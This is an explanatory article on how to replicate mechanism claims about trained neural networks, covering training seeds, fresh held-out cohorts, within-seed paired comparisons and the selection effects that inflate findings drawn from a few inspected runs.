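# Fresh Held-Out Cohorts and Fixed Seeds: Replicating Claims About How Learned Models Work

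## What is a mechanism claim, and what does a random seed decide?

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by arithmetic on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training gradually adjusts until the outputs fit the task. Nobody writes down the procedure the trained network ends up using, so researchers who want to know how it works have to examine its internals. They often report a mechanism claim, which is a statement that a trained model produces a behaviour through a particular internal structure or process. This kind of work on language models is called mechanistic interpretability. Neuroscientists do similar work with small networks that they train on memory or navigation tasks.

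Training also involves chance. The weights start at random values and the examples arrive in random order, and a single number, the training seed, usually initializes the random number generators for both. Changing only the seed produces a different network. A mechanism found in a few networks may therefore be a general result of the training method, or it may be particular to those networks. Many separate 2026 preprints try to distinguish these cases using much the same procedure. After finding a mechanism in some networks, the researchers list new seeds in advance, train new networks from them, score them all on the same test sequences and compare conditions within each seed. The practice does not seem to have started with any one paper. It borrows from preregistration (fixing a test before seeing its results), paired experiments and older studies of how much results vary between seeds.

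### A network that remembers an angle

In an invented example, a researcher trains three recurrent networks. Each reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of 128 numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The network receives a compass heading at the first step and turning speeds over the next hundred steps, then has to output the current heading at the end. The researcher plots each network's hidden states in two dimensions and sees a ring every time, with similar headings side by side and 359 degrees next to 0. The researcher claims that the network stores the angle in a ring-shaped set of hidden states.

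Real networks do behave like this. In *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system* (2019), the activity of a recurrent network trained on head direction settles into a "compass-like geometry", and the angle determines the position along it. In a textbook ring attractor, every point on the ring is a resting point, so a state left anywhere on it stays there. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues explain in *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) that almost any small change to the network destroys this property. A ring survives, but the state drifts slowly along it, usually towards a limited number of separate resting points, and that number varies from network to network. The researcher therefore has to say whether the claim is "stores the angle on a slow ring", which could hold for every network, or "has eight resting points", which could hold for only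 one.

A replication also needs a clear standard for what counts as finding the same mechanism again. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists several ways parts of two networks might correspond: they do the same job, sit in the same place, appear at the same point in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or have the same geometry. The invented claim is about function and geometry. There is no reason to expect units 17 and 90 to carry the ring in the next network, because hidden units are numbered arbitrarily.

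Even then the sentence about the ring packs three claims together, and they need different evidence.

The readout claim is that the heading can be read from the hidden state. To test this, the researcher fits a simple function from hidden state to heading on some sequences and checks its error on others.

The dependence claim is that the network's answers depend on the ring. Reading the heading off the hidden state does not establish this, because a hidden state can contain information that the network doesn't use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, make the same point about models of moving objects, where a physical quantity may be decodable even though the model's step-to-step dynamics never use it. To test dependence, the researcher has to intervene in the network. One way is to push the hidden state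 a quarter of the way round the ring in mid-sequence and see whether the final answer shifts by 90 degrees. Another is ablation, which means removing or disabling part of a network to see what depends on it.

The population claim is that training usually produces the ring. "Usually" refers to all the networks this training procedure could produce, one for each possible seed, and a single network is one draw from that population. One network can show that a ring is possible or, if it has no ring, refute the claim that training always produces one. Probing it further can't show how often rings appear, because that requires training networks from other seeds. Even three networks with rings would be weak evidence, because if only half of all seeds led to a ring, all three would still have one an eighth of the time.

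Trott describes mechanistic research in these terms, as inference from sampled models to a population. He calls different seeds of one architecture, trained on the same data, arguably the simplest population to study. Someone who only wants to understand one model can stop at the dependence claim. Most papers are meant to support broader claims, and van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) warn in *PolyPythias* that conclusions from single training runs may mislead.

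A run is one model trained from one training seed. The discovery cohort is the three networks the researcher examined while forming the idea. To test the population claim, the researcher could train ten new networks that nobody looks at until the claim and its test are final. Those ten would be a fresh held-out cohort. Suppose the researcher also suspects that noise helps the ring to form, and trains two networks from each seed, one with small random disturbances of the hidden state and one without. These two conditions are called arms.

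Finally, a trajectory is one sequence of headings and turns. Testing a network on a thousand trajectories measures that network's score precisely, but it doesn't show how a network from another training run would score. The training run is therefore the unit of replication, meaning the thing a researcher must repeat independently to test the claim. *Symmetry, Defects, and Diffusion in Continuous-Memory Recurrent Networks* (Mo, 2026) studies recurrent networks that keep track of two angles, much like the invented example, and scores each on 1,000 noisy trajectories. The paper states, "Trajectories are nested samples, not additional training seeds."

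### What one seed controls

In PolyPythias, a family of language models with ten runs at each of five sizes, one seed settles both the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches. It does more than reorder the examples. The software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length, so each seed produces sequences that no other run sees. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, count further sources of variation, among them the sampling of the data, random alterations of training examples and the choice of settings such as the learning rate. Models that learn by acting add still more. For the angle network with its two arms, a sensible allocation looks like this:

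| Source of randomness | What it settles | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The network before any training | New for each seed, the same in both arms |
| Data order | Which headings and turns arrive in which batch | New for each seed, the same in both arms |
| Training noise | The disturbances of the hidden state | New for each seed, from a generator of its own |
| Environment | Absent here; in a game or simulator, the layouts and events a model meets | New for each seed in training, the same for all models at test |
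| Action sampling | Absent here; in a model that chooses moves, which move it draws | A generator of its own |
| Evaluation noise | Disturbances during the test | The same for every model |

One number can seed all of these, provided that the code derives a separate random stream for each and the researchers know which streams the number affects. Without separate streams, two runs can diverge unnoticed. Suppose the noise arm draws its noise from the same generator that picks the training sequences. After the first batch, the generator will be further along in the noise arm than in the other arm, so the two networks will train on different sequences from then on, even though both are labeled with the same seed.

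A seed sometimes controls less than its users assume. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on routing image information through a language model, reports results over training seeds 1, 2 and 3. According to its appendix, the seed controlled the initial weights and the dropout (random switching-off of units during training) but not the data shuffle, so all three runs saw the same batches in the same order. The paper treats the spread in results as a lower bound on the full variation.

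Varying only one seed probably understates the variation between runs, though the shortfall may be modest. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) used separate seeds for initial weights and data order, and trained five language models under each condition. The standard deviation between runs was 0.0082 when both seeds varied, 0.0076 when only the weight seed varied and 0.0072 when only the data seed varied. If the two sources contributed independently, the combined figure would have been about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but varying either seed alone seems to produce most of the spread. Seeds can also affect behaviour that an ordinary test score doesn't measure. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), initial weights and data order mattered about equally for behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of input, and neither affected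 accuracy on the familiar kind.

Seeds can also collide. Mo calculated the seed for each random role from the run's label using simple arithmetic, and later found that the formulas could reuse the same stream of random numbers in different roles and in neighbouring runs. For instance, a rule that uses *s* for the weights and *s* + 1 for the data gives run 6's data and run 7's weights the same stream. Distinct labels therefore did not make the six original runs independent. Mo kept those runs only as a historical record, gave every role its own stream, checked all the scheduled seeds for collisions and trained twenty fresh sets of networks.

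Published models can be mislabeled. Besides its main runs, PolyPythias includes variants of the 160-million-parameter model that supposedly change only the initial weights or only the data order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used such variants to separate the two factors, and suggested that its results might be somewhat more sensitive to data order than to initial weights. Two months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) checked the released files in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. The three "weight-seed" models started from different random weights at step 0, but by step 1 all three had exactly the same weights as the original model. They also shared its data order. The data orders of the other variants did not match their labels either.

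If the earlier paper used the released files unchanged, its comparison of initial weights hardly varied the initial weights. The models differed only in a trace of the first gradient left in the optimizer, the routine that updates the weights. Yet by the end of training, that trace had made them differ from the original model about as much as the data-order variants did.

### Reproducing a run and replicating a claim

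Rerunning the same code with the same seed answers a different question from training on new seeds. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results from studies of the same question that each obtain their own data. The National Academies note that the Association for Computing Machinery had adopted nearly the reverse definitions in 2016, so "reproduction" in a computer science paper may mean either.

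When a claim is about what training usually produces, each training run is one data point. Retraining the angle network from seed 1 and getting the same ring is a reproduction. It shows that the code does what the researcher reported and that no setting went unrecorded, but it gives no evidence about other seeds, because it produces the same network again. Training ten networks from ten new seeds is a replication. Moving to a different architecture or task tests generalizability, the report's word for whether a result holds in other contexts or populations.

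After rewriting the seed scheme, Mo checked the computation by running the old seed values through the new code, which produced identical training curves and weights. He then tested the claim with the twenty fresh sets.

A seed fixes a training run only together with the software and hardware, so large models are harder to reproduce than they might seem. Tang and colleagues retrained the 160-million-parameter Pythia model with its original seed and the older code, but on eight graphics processors instead of 32. That changes the order in which the machine adds numbers, and tiny rounding differences can grow over 143,000 steps. They then measured how readily a hidden preference, such as a liking for one animal, passes from one model to another through training data that never mentions it. The preference passed between the rerun and the original only about as well as between models with the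 same initial weights but different data orders. A second rerun, on newer code, followed a different learning-rate schedule. Failed reproductions like these are weak evidence against a mechanism claim, but they do mean that nobody can recover a lost model from its seed alone.

### Two kinds of pair

Comparisons within a seed come in two forms, and papers use the word "paired" for both.

In an intervention pair, the arms are two treatments of one trained network. In the invented example, the researcher pushes the hidden state along the ring, then returns to the same moment in the same sequence and pushes it equally far in a random direction. Liu and Chen do something close to this. Their model tracks two colliding objects with a hidden state of 192 numbers. They add one small patch to that state, meant to change an object's velocity, and let the model run on its own for twelve steps. They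 also run the same network with no patch, with random patches of equal size, and with patches meant for the wrong object or the wrong time. These controls matter because almost any disturbance of a hidden state changes something. When they tried to edit an object's position instead, the patch failed the comparison with its controls, and they make no such claim for position.

The two sides of an intervention pair differ only in the intervention, so the difference in score comes from the intervention. This is strong evidence for the dependence claim in that network. To learn whether the same dependence holds in the networks that training usually produces, the researcher has to repeat the pair in new training runs, because even a thousand pairs inside one network test only one run.

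A training pair addresses what the training method does by comparing two networks that start from the same seed under different arms, such as the angle network trained with noise and its twin trained without. The match is looser here because, although the twins share their initial weights and training sequences, their weights diverge as soon as the arms produce different updates. How much the shared start still helps by the end can be judged only from the scores. If the arms have different architectures, the same seed may not give them the same initial weights.

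Mo uses both forms. He trains five arms that share initial weights and data within each seed. Comparing them shows which geometry each objective leads to and how good the resulting network's memory is. In a companion experiment with four or eight angles, he takes a finished network and changes only the parameters that set the sizes of its circles, keeping the other weights, the inputs and the noise the same. This swap shows how geometry alone affects memory after training.

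### The protocol in outline

1. Find the mechanism in a discovery cohort, and turn the claim into a measurement that could come out against it.
2. Settle the arms, the score, the analysis and any equivalence margin (a difference, chosen in advance, below which two arms count as practically equal), and list the new seeds.
3. Run every arm on every listed seed, and keep each run whatever its result.
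4. Score all the models on one shared set of test trajectories.
5. Subtract one arm's score from the other's within each seed, and judge the claim on those differences, one per seed.

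## How much does a learned mechanism change when only the seed changes?

Networks that differ only in their training seed usually score about equally well, but they can depend on the same layer to very different degrees. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, trained a 24-layer language model from two seeds. The two runs had almost the same loss on held-out text (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word), 2.702 and 2.701. Kim then disabled the same middle layer in each, which raised the loss by 2.26 in one run and by 0.56 in the other.

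Researchers can easily miss differences like this. Most analyses of circuits (the small sub-networks thought to produce particular behaviours) cover only one model, according to *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models develop during training.

Studies of recurrent networks have found both varied and near-identical solutions. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), networks reached qualitatively different solutions to every task studied, and some of the differences appeared only when the networks had to extrapolate. By contrast, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that on many neuroscience-style tasks, training can favour simple solutions so strongly that different networks end up with effectively the same one. Some tasks probably allow more alternatives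 than others. The answer also depends on whether researchers compare where a component sits, when it appears, what rule it follows or what happens without it.

### Where the parts sit and when they appear

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights set how much information it takes from each.

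Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, asked whether two teams that trained the same architecture on the same data would get the same attention heads. They trained 26 variants of a GPT-style model, with two to twelve layers, using 50 seeds for each variant except the twelve-layer ones, which got five. They gave every model the same 100 prompts and recorded the attention weights. For each head in a reference run, they found the most similar head in the same layer of every other run and averaged the similarity scores. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 when two heads spread their attention in the same proportions.

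In eight-layer models with eight heads per layer, the average best-match score was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least stable, and this dip in scores was larger in deeper models. Letting a head match any head in any layer raised the scores only slightly, so heads moving to a neighbouring layer can't explain much of the dip.

The 0.70 is hard to interpret by itself. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads can have a fairly high cosine similarity, and taking the best of eight candidates raises the score further. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours, while heads in the middle layers are more distinct. An early head may match well partly because several heads in its layer would match about as well. The score fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50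 tokens, so it partly reflects the choice of test inputs.

Stability depended on the optimizer too. Switching to AdamW, which also shrinks the weights a little at each step, made heads in the deeper models clearly more stable and left their predictions about as good as before. How well a mechanism replicates across seeds can thus depend on a setting that hardly affects the test score. The residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer takes as input and adds to, appeared more stable than the heads, but this comparison is looser because Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure for it.

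When a mechanism appears in training can vary much less between seeds than where it appears in the model. Trott studied 1-back heads, which attend mainly to the preceding token, in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, measuring each head's attention to that token at 16 points in training. In every size, strong 1-back attention appeared after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The curves of different seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, against 0.95 for models of different sizes. All the curves start low, rise and level off, which inflates these correlations, so the shared onset between about 500 and 2,000 steps is stronger evidence of regular timing.

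The position of these heads varied more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not test whether the models rely on them to predict text.

When a new seed moves a mechanism to another layer, the circuit can change too. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), small transformers learned to process nested brackets using specialized attention in layer 1. One additional seed reached comparable accuracy on distant brackets with specialized attention in layer 0. The paper calls this a qualitatively different circuit but treats it as an open question about uniqueness, "rather than a failure of our discovered mechanism". That seed would have been a counterexample if the claim had named layer 1.

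### Which rule the network follows

Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, found networks with near-perfect scores that responded to the same change in opposite ways. They trained 26-million-parameter transformers on artificial documents made of short statements, each assigning a value to an object's attribute. One attribute receives an old value several times and later a new value once, and the network must report the current value. Because the new value always appears just once, a network can answer every training question correctly by choosing either the latest value or the rarest.

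To separate these rules, Liao and Liang edited test documents so that the old value appeared once and the new value many times. They did not change the final update, so the correct answer stayed the same. They recorded the share of 400 documents in which the edit shifted the network towards the old value, now the rare one. A share near 1 means the network favours rare values, and a share near 0 means it favours repeated ones.

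The experiment had 25 conditions, or cells, which combined five repetition counts with five distances between the last update and the question. Each cell had three seeds. All 75 runs were at least 99.9% accurate. Pooled over seeds and distances, the results look orderly:

| Times the old value appears | Mean share favouring the rare value | Training step of the sharpest improvement, by seed |
|---|---|---|
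| 3 | 0.479 | 4,220 to 6,100 |
| 5 | 0.768 | 1,740 to 2,660 |
| 8 | 0.858 | 740 to 1,180 |
| 12 | 0.962 | 400 to 420 (two seeds) |
| 16 | 0.879 | 400 (two seeds) |

The preference for rare values grew stronger with more repetition, up to 12 repetitions. Most of the drop at 16 came from one seed. Individual cells were far less consistent. In 13 of the 25, the share differed by more than 0.3 between seeds, and in eight cells it was above one half for some seeds and below for others. In the most variable cell, the three seeds gave 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977. Either extreme run alone would have given an overwhelmingly significant result, but the two results would have contradicted each other. Testing more documents wouldn't have revealed this variation between seeds, because the standard error from sampling documents was only 0.025.

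Liao and Liang attribute the spread to how they built the documents. Both rules give the same answer on every training document, so the training loss doesn't favor either. The loss does reward learning to retrieve the value, and the timing of that step replicated well. In the table, the ranges for three, five and eight repetitions don't overlap. In 65 of the 75 runs, documents with more repetitions also produced a stronger response, whichever rule the run favored. The direction of the response therefore varied more between runs than its sensitivity to repetition did.

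Some of the spread may come from stopping training too early. When Liao and Liang kept the seed and data the same but doubled the training schedule, the share in one cell changed by 0.55. In another run, the share rose from 0.34 at step 10,000 to 0.86 at step 12,000, while accuracy stayed at 100%. Measuring three seeds at one step can't show whether the networks would eventually end up with similar shares.

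These documents were deliberately ambiguous, but networks trained on less contrived tasks can also differ in some ways and agree in others. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures for the same task and loss. Across those runs, the group of units producing the theta rhythm largely remained relatively independent of the others.

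### How large the effect is

Different runs can show the same effect at different sizes. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, studied networks that compress observations into an internal state and predict how actions will change it, which lets a planner test actions without carrying them out. Vakalis applied the same actions in a simulator and inside the network, then compared their effects on one physical quantity after five steps. A score of 1 means the network predicted the effect perfectly, and a score below 0 means that assuming no effect would have been more accurate.

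On Finger Spin, a simulated task in which a finger spins an object, Vakalis tested three runs of one architecture. All three showed what the paper calls an intervention gap, meaning that a reading taken from the predicted outcome was less accurate than one taken the same way from the real outcome. Their scores were −0.869, 0.287 and 0.367. Only the first gap was severe by the paper's definition, which requires the score and its whole 95% interval to lie below zero. Someone who trained only that network might have concluded that this architecture gets the effects of actions badly wrong on this task.

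On Cheetah, a running task, all three runs of the same architecture were severe, with scores between −6.33 and −3.36. Five runs of another architecture, PreJEPA, all showed the gap on Cheetah, but none was severe. Those five shared a frozen image encoder, so changing the seed changed only the part that predicts the next state. The gap appeared in every run on both tasks, but it is the easier criterion to meet, because almost any imperfect prediction will be worse than a reading of the real outcome.

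Kim built this distinction into a rule. His models have one stack of layers that stores context and another that predicts the next token, and each main model has two seeds. An effect replicates in size if it has the same sign in both seeds and the larger value is at most 1.5 times the smaller. In the 24-layer model described above, limiting the predicting stack to the nearest 64 positions raised the loss by about 0.29 in one seed and 0.35 in the other, which meets the rule. Disabling the middle layer raised it by 2.26 and 0.56, so Kim uses that effect only as evidence of direction. In a larger model, disabling the corresponding layer raised the loss by 0.47 and 0.11, also about a fourfold difference.

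Some effects fall into Kim's last group, "not replicated". He tested whether removing the three heads in the context stack that attend most to the previous token hurt copying more than removing other heads did. Outside the 24-layer model just described, the results were inconsistent. In a related design, removing random sets of three heads did at least as much damage as removing these three in 4 of 100 cases for one seed, and in none for the other. After correction for multiple tests, only the second seed passed. The effects in the two runs may still be quite similar, because one pass and one fail is weak evidence that they differ.

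Two seeds are also a weak basis for saying that something does replicate, because two signs agree by chance half the time.

### What counts as the same mechanism?

Trott argues that doing the same job is the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and that agreement in position or development adds confidence. The choice of criterion can decide whether a replication succeeds. Suppose the researcher with the angle network trains ten more networks and compares each with the first one. The results below are invented:

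| Criterion | What the researcher checks | Networks that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Units 17 and 90 carry most of the heading information | 0 of 10 |
| Geometry | The hidden states form a slow ring with the headings in order | 10 of 10 |
| Detailed dynamics | The ring has eight stable resting points | 2 of 10 |
| Function | Pushing the state a quarter of the way round shifts the answer by about 90 degrees | 9 of 10 |
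| Development | The ring appears before training step 2,000 | 7 of 10 |
| Effect of removal, direction | Removing the ring's plane from the hidden state raises the error | 10 of 10 |
| Effect of removal, size | The rise is within a factor of 1.5 of the rise in the first network | 5 of 10 |

The claim that networks store the angle on a slow ring does well here, but the claim that they store it in eight resting points fails. If the researcher chose a row after seeing the results, almost any outcome could count as a success.

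Real networks show a similar split between the geometry and dynamics rows. Ságodi and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of architecture and hidden size to remember an angle. The networks that learned well shared the slow ring, but their resting points on it differed. Over the 256 steps used in training, the memory error depended on how fast the state drifted along the ring, and networks with different numbers of resting points could perform equally well. Over much longer periods, networks with fewer resting points remembered the angle less accurately. The ring is therefore enough to explain good performance at the trained length, but predicting how a particular network will perform over much longer periods also requires knowing its resting points.

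A geometric criterion must also specify which differences to ignore. The ring may lie in a different plane of the 128-dimensional hidden state in each network, so the networks would seem not to match if we compared the raw numbers. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found a similar effect across nine seeds of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, on one seed. When applied to another seed, it reconstructed the activity worse than a constant average would have. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two networks, the reconstruction was almost as good as on the original seed. A rotation preserves distances and angles, so it can't turn a line into a ring. A more flexible mapping might, so a match found that way would be weaker evidence that the networks share the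 same geometry.

Runs that match in overall geometry may still differ in how much each component matters. McCann used one run of a much smaller transformer to predict how much removing each component would affect the other runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.69 with the measured effects, below the 0.99 threshold McCann had set in advance.

Another approach is to check whether the same small program describes both networks, regardless of where each network implements it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines two networks as sharing an interpretation when one program is a causal abstraction of each. Roughly, changing a variable in the program must have the same consequences as changing the matching part of the network. The paper's test cases are transformers that implement the same program but range from two to six layers and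 two to eight heads, so they would fail any strict test of location.

Researchers also have to decide how many networks must pass. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, decided this before training. They trained networks to remember a heading, giving each one the wiring of the heading circuit from one of four flies. They used two ways of setting the adjustable parameters for each fly's wiring and trained five seeds of each combination, for a total of 40 networks in eight groups. A network passed if its activity formed a ring and, after a disturbance, returned to the ring more than five times as fast as it drifted along it. A group passed if at least three of its five networks passed.

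Four networks never learned the task, and Yad and Nabila excluded them under a rule they had also registered. Of the remaining 36 networks, 31 passed (86%, or 78% of all 40 trained), and so did all eight groups. When Yad and Nabila silenced one class of inhibitory neurons in those 31 networks, the memory error rose in every network, but only 26 lost the ring by the registered test. If every trained network had been required to pass, these results would have counted against the claim.

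## Why is a fresh cohort needed if the first finding already held in several runs?

Researchers often decide what to test while looking at the runs that later serve as their evidence. The researcher who claimed to find a ring in three angle networks had to choose which subspace (set of directions in the hidden state) to plot, and in a deeper network would also have had to choose a layer. The researcher also had to decide how to measure a ring, how clear it must be to count, which checkpoint (saved stage of training) to use, and which failed networks to leave out. Each choice may be reasonable, but if the researcher tried several options and kept the ones that gave the clearest rings, the three networks will fit the claim partly because the researcher tailored the claim to them.

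Such choices can greatly change a result. In one of Liao and Liang's runs, choosing a later checkpoint would have reversed the conclusion, and Yad and Nabila's success rate depended on whether they counted failed networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites evidence that activation patching, which swaps activity from one input into the processing of another, can also give different results depending on how the researcher corrupts the input and scores the output. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a survey in which seemingly minor changes to an ablation strongly affected how well a circuit appeared to explain a behaviour.

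The options multiply quickly. The textbook chapter *Preregistration* imagines five decisions with five justifiable options each, which already allow 3,125 different analyses.

### The best of eight

Suppose the researcher thinks the angle network depends on some small subspace and has eight candidates for it. In each of the three networks, the researcher removes each candidate in turn, measures the error, and subtracts the error after removing a random subspace of the same size. This gives three paired differences per candidate. Suppose also that none of the eight matters more than a random subspace, so the true mean difference is zero, and that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.04 across networks.

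The mean of three differences then has a standard error of 0.04/√3, or about 0.023. If the eight means are independent and normally distributed, the largest will average 1.42 standard errors above zero, or about 0.033. The researcher would report that gain for the winning subspace. Its expected gain on fresh runs is zero, because the researcher didn't use those runs to choose it.

The winning candidate may also look consistent. A candidate with no real effect has a one in eight chance of showing a positive difference in all three networks. With eight independent candidates like this, the chance that at least one does so is about 66%. So even when there is nothing to find, the researcher will probably have a candidate that held in every run.

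Inspecting more runs makes the false gain smaller, while trying more candidates makes it larger:

| Runs inspected | Standard error | Expected gain, best of 8 | Expected gain, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.041 |
| 30 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.024 |

Inspecting more runs shrinks the false gain and the standard error at the same rate, so the best of eight stays 1.42 standard errors above zero. With thirty runs the winner's gain is tiny, but it is just as likely to pass an ordinary significance test as it would be with three.

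The example is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes the candidates' scores are independent. All eight candidates come from the same three networks, so their scores probably rise and fall together. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the winner's expected gain would drop from 0.033 to 0.023. Even if one subspace does matter, the first estimate of its effect will tend to be too high, because the researcher is more likely to pick it when chance has exaggerated that effect.

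### From preregistration to held-out seeds

A researcher who kept a complete list of candidates could correct for their number without training anything new. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, did this for 36 possible effects inside one language model. The question for each was whether the change in internal activity between two operations, such as "next" and "previous", would carry over from one set of symbols to another. Shan fixed the list in advance and kept all 36 in the correction, even those that never qualified for measurement. Five passed on the first set of data and three on the second, but only one passed on both. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests that statisticians develop similar corrections for studies that screen thousands of neurons.

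The correction fails when nobody knows how many tests to correct for. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, explain why counting the tests a researcher actually ran isn't enough. Someone who looks at the data and then runs one analysis might have run a different one if the data had looked different. Gelman and Loken call this the garden of forking paths. The angle researcher may have plotted only one subspace, but picked it because something ring-like was already visible there. A fresh cohort removes the need for a count, because the researcher tests one claim on networks that influenced none of the choices that led to it.

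Scientists have long separated generating an idea from checking it. Wagenmakers, Dutilh and Sarafoglou (2018), in *The Creativity-Verification Cycle in Psychological Science*, trace how the two interact through centuries of theories about scientific inquiry. Methodologists usually call these exploratory and confirmatory work. Nosek and colleagues prefer "postdiction" for explaining data one has already seen and "prediction" for testing an idea on new data. They use preregistration to keep the two apart.

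One of their suggestions closely resembles the fresh held-out cohort. They propose that laboratories able to collect data quickly treat every first experiment as exploratory. When a laboratory finds something interesting, it uses the original design and analysis script as the preregistration and runs the experiment again. They write, "Easy data acquisition is a gift". Researchers who train small networks can also collect data easily, since a new cohort requires only a list of seeds and some computing time.

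*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that valid statistical inference doesn't require preregistration. Rubin (2025) points out that neither statisticians nor philosophers have agreed on a formal definition of the exploratory/confirmatory distinction. Nosek and colleagues base their case for preregistration partly on hindsight bias, the tendency to see a result as predictable once it is known, but Rubin quotes a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues which says that researchers have taken this bias about their own predictions for granted. Nosek and colleagues themselves wrote that there was not yet enough experimental evidence that preregistration makes findings more reproducible.

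The first criticism is correct for the eight subspaces, where a complete list would allow a valid correction. But none of the criticisms removes the selection effect. The false gain of 0.033 comes from taking the largest of eight noisy numbers, so it doesn't depend on the researcher's memory or career incentives.

Several 2026 studies of learned models separate the runs they use for choosing from the runs they use for testing. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) used separate seeds for its pilot and excluded the pilot from the confirmatory analysis. In *When Branch-Local Shunting Helps* (2026), Safaai, Richards and colleagues compare ways for artificial neurons to combine their inputs. They tuned each one with the same search over settings and the same seeds, then froze the choices and scored them on an untouched test set. McCann adds that registering a pass mark, as well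 as fixing the runs, prevents researchers from quietly substituting a weaker claim when the original falls short.

### A best run that did not repeat

Chen and Feng (2026), in *MedForge-RSI*, studied a detector of AI-altered medical scans that is meant to improve after deployment while its weights stay frozen. In each of 20 rounds, the system reviews its errors on 40 new labeled images, proposes notes and small image-analysis tools for later use, and keeps the proposals that pass an acceptance test. Chen and Feng registered 49 configurations of this system. The configuration with the highest final accuracy on the main test set calibrated the tools' readings and kept the detector's standing instructions fixed. It scored 87.0%, compared with 79.5% for a control that learned nothing.

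Chen and Feng then reran the winning configuration on two new streams of learning images, with the same test images and settings, and it scored 76.5% and 74.5%. The mean of the three runs is 79.3%, which they describe as statistically indistinguishable from the control. But that mean includes the run for which they singled out this configuration. The two fresh runs average 75.5%, four points below the control. Two runs are too few to show that the configuration lowers the score, but they don't support the original gain.

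Registration didn't prevent this, because researchers can still pick the highest of several dozen registered results. Nosek and colleagues describe a similar case in which a laboratory preregisters everything and gets one positive result in twenty tries, which is about what chance would produce.

The lucky run also distorted other comparisons. Chen and Feng added eight more components, one at a time, to the 87.0% configuration, and every version scored lower, by between 1 and 24 points. They warn that these losses are overstated because the starting score did not replicate. For example, adding a memory of past errors appears to lower the score by one point, but that version still scored 86.0%, well above the control. The choice of round could also change the conclusion. Another configuration peaked at 87.5% in round 3, eight points above the control, but finished at 78.5%, one point below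 it.

A configuration that merges three separate reviews of the errors held up better when rerun, scoring 86.5% at first and 81.5% on a new stream. Chen and Feng average the two scores and call the result a genuine improvement of 4.5 points over the control. But only the second score is fresh, and it is two points above the control, or four images out of 200.

### Three lucky seeds

Naming the seeds in advance rules out choosing them for their results, but a small set can still be unrepresentative by chance. *Two Routes to the Middle* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied image classifiers that learn ten tasks in sequence. Each classifier has twelve blocks, but to save storage, only four keep adding separate parameters for each new task. The researchers chose these four using a model of how the human visual cortex responds to images. For comparison, they trained classifiers that used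 the four deepest blocks and the same amount of storage.

On one pretrained network, iBOT, the method averaged 69.60% over seeds 0, 1 and 2. It beat the deepest blocks on every seed, by 0.75 points on average. The method was also run on thirteen more seeds, but the deepest blocks were not, and seeds 0 to 2 turned out to be the method's best three of the sixteen. Its mean over all sixteen was 68.88%, which is 0.03 points above the deepest blocks' mean on seeds 0 to 2.

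Huang and colleagues fixed the seeds by index before the runs, so they did not select them by their results. Three seeds named in advance have a 1 in 560 chance of being the best three of sixteen, although such a coincidence is more likely to appear somewhere in a paper with many configurations. On a second pretrained network, AugReg, the margin barely changed, from 0.68 points to 0.75.

Even so, 0.03 isn't necessarily the better estimate for iBOT. The original margin of 0.75 comes from running both arms on the same seeds, while the revised one comes from sixteen runs of one arm and three of the other. The original is fairer if seeds 0 to 2 happened to suit both arms, but most of it was luck if they suited only the researchers' method. Running the deepest-block arm on the other thirteen seeds would help distinguish these two cases.

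### How fresh is a fresh test?

"Held-out" can refer to new test data, new networks or a new task, and these test different claims:

| What is new | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation noise or test sequences | The trained networks | Did the finding depend on the particular tests? |
| Training seeds | Architecture, task and source of training data | Does this training procedure usually produce the mechanism? |
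| Training data drawn again from the same source | Architecture and task | Did the mechanism depend on quirks of one data set? |
| Environment, such as another task or simulator | The claim and the way of measuring it | How far does the claim extend? |

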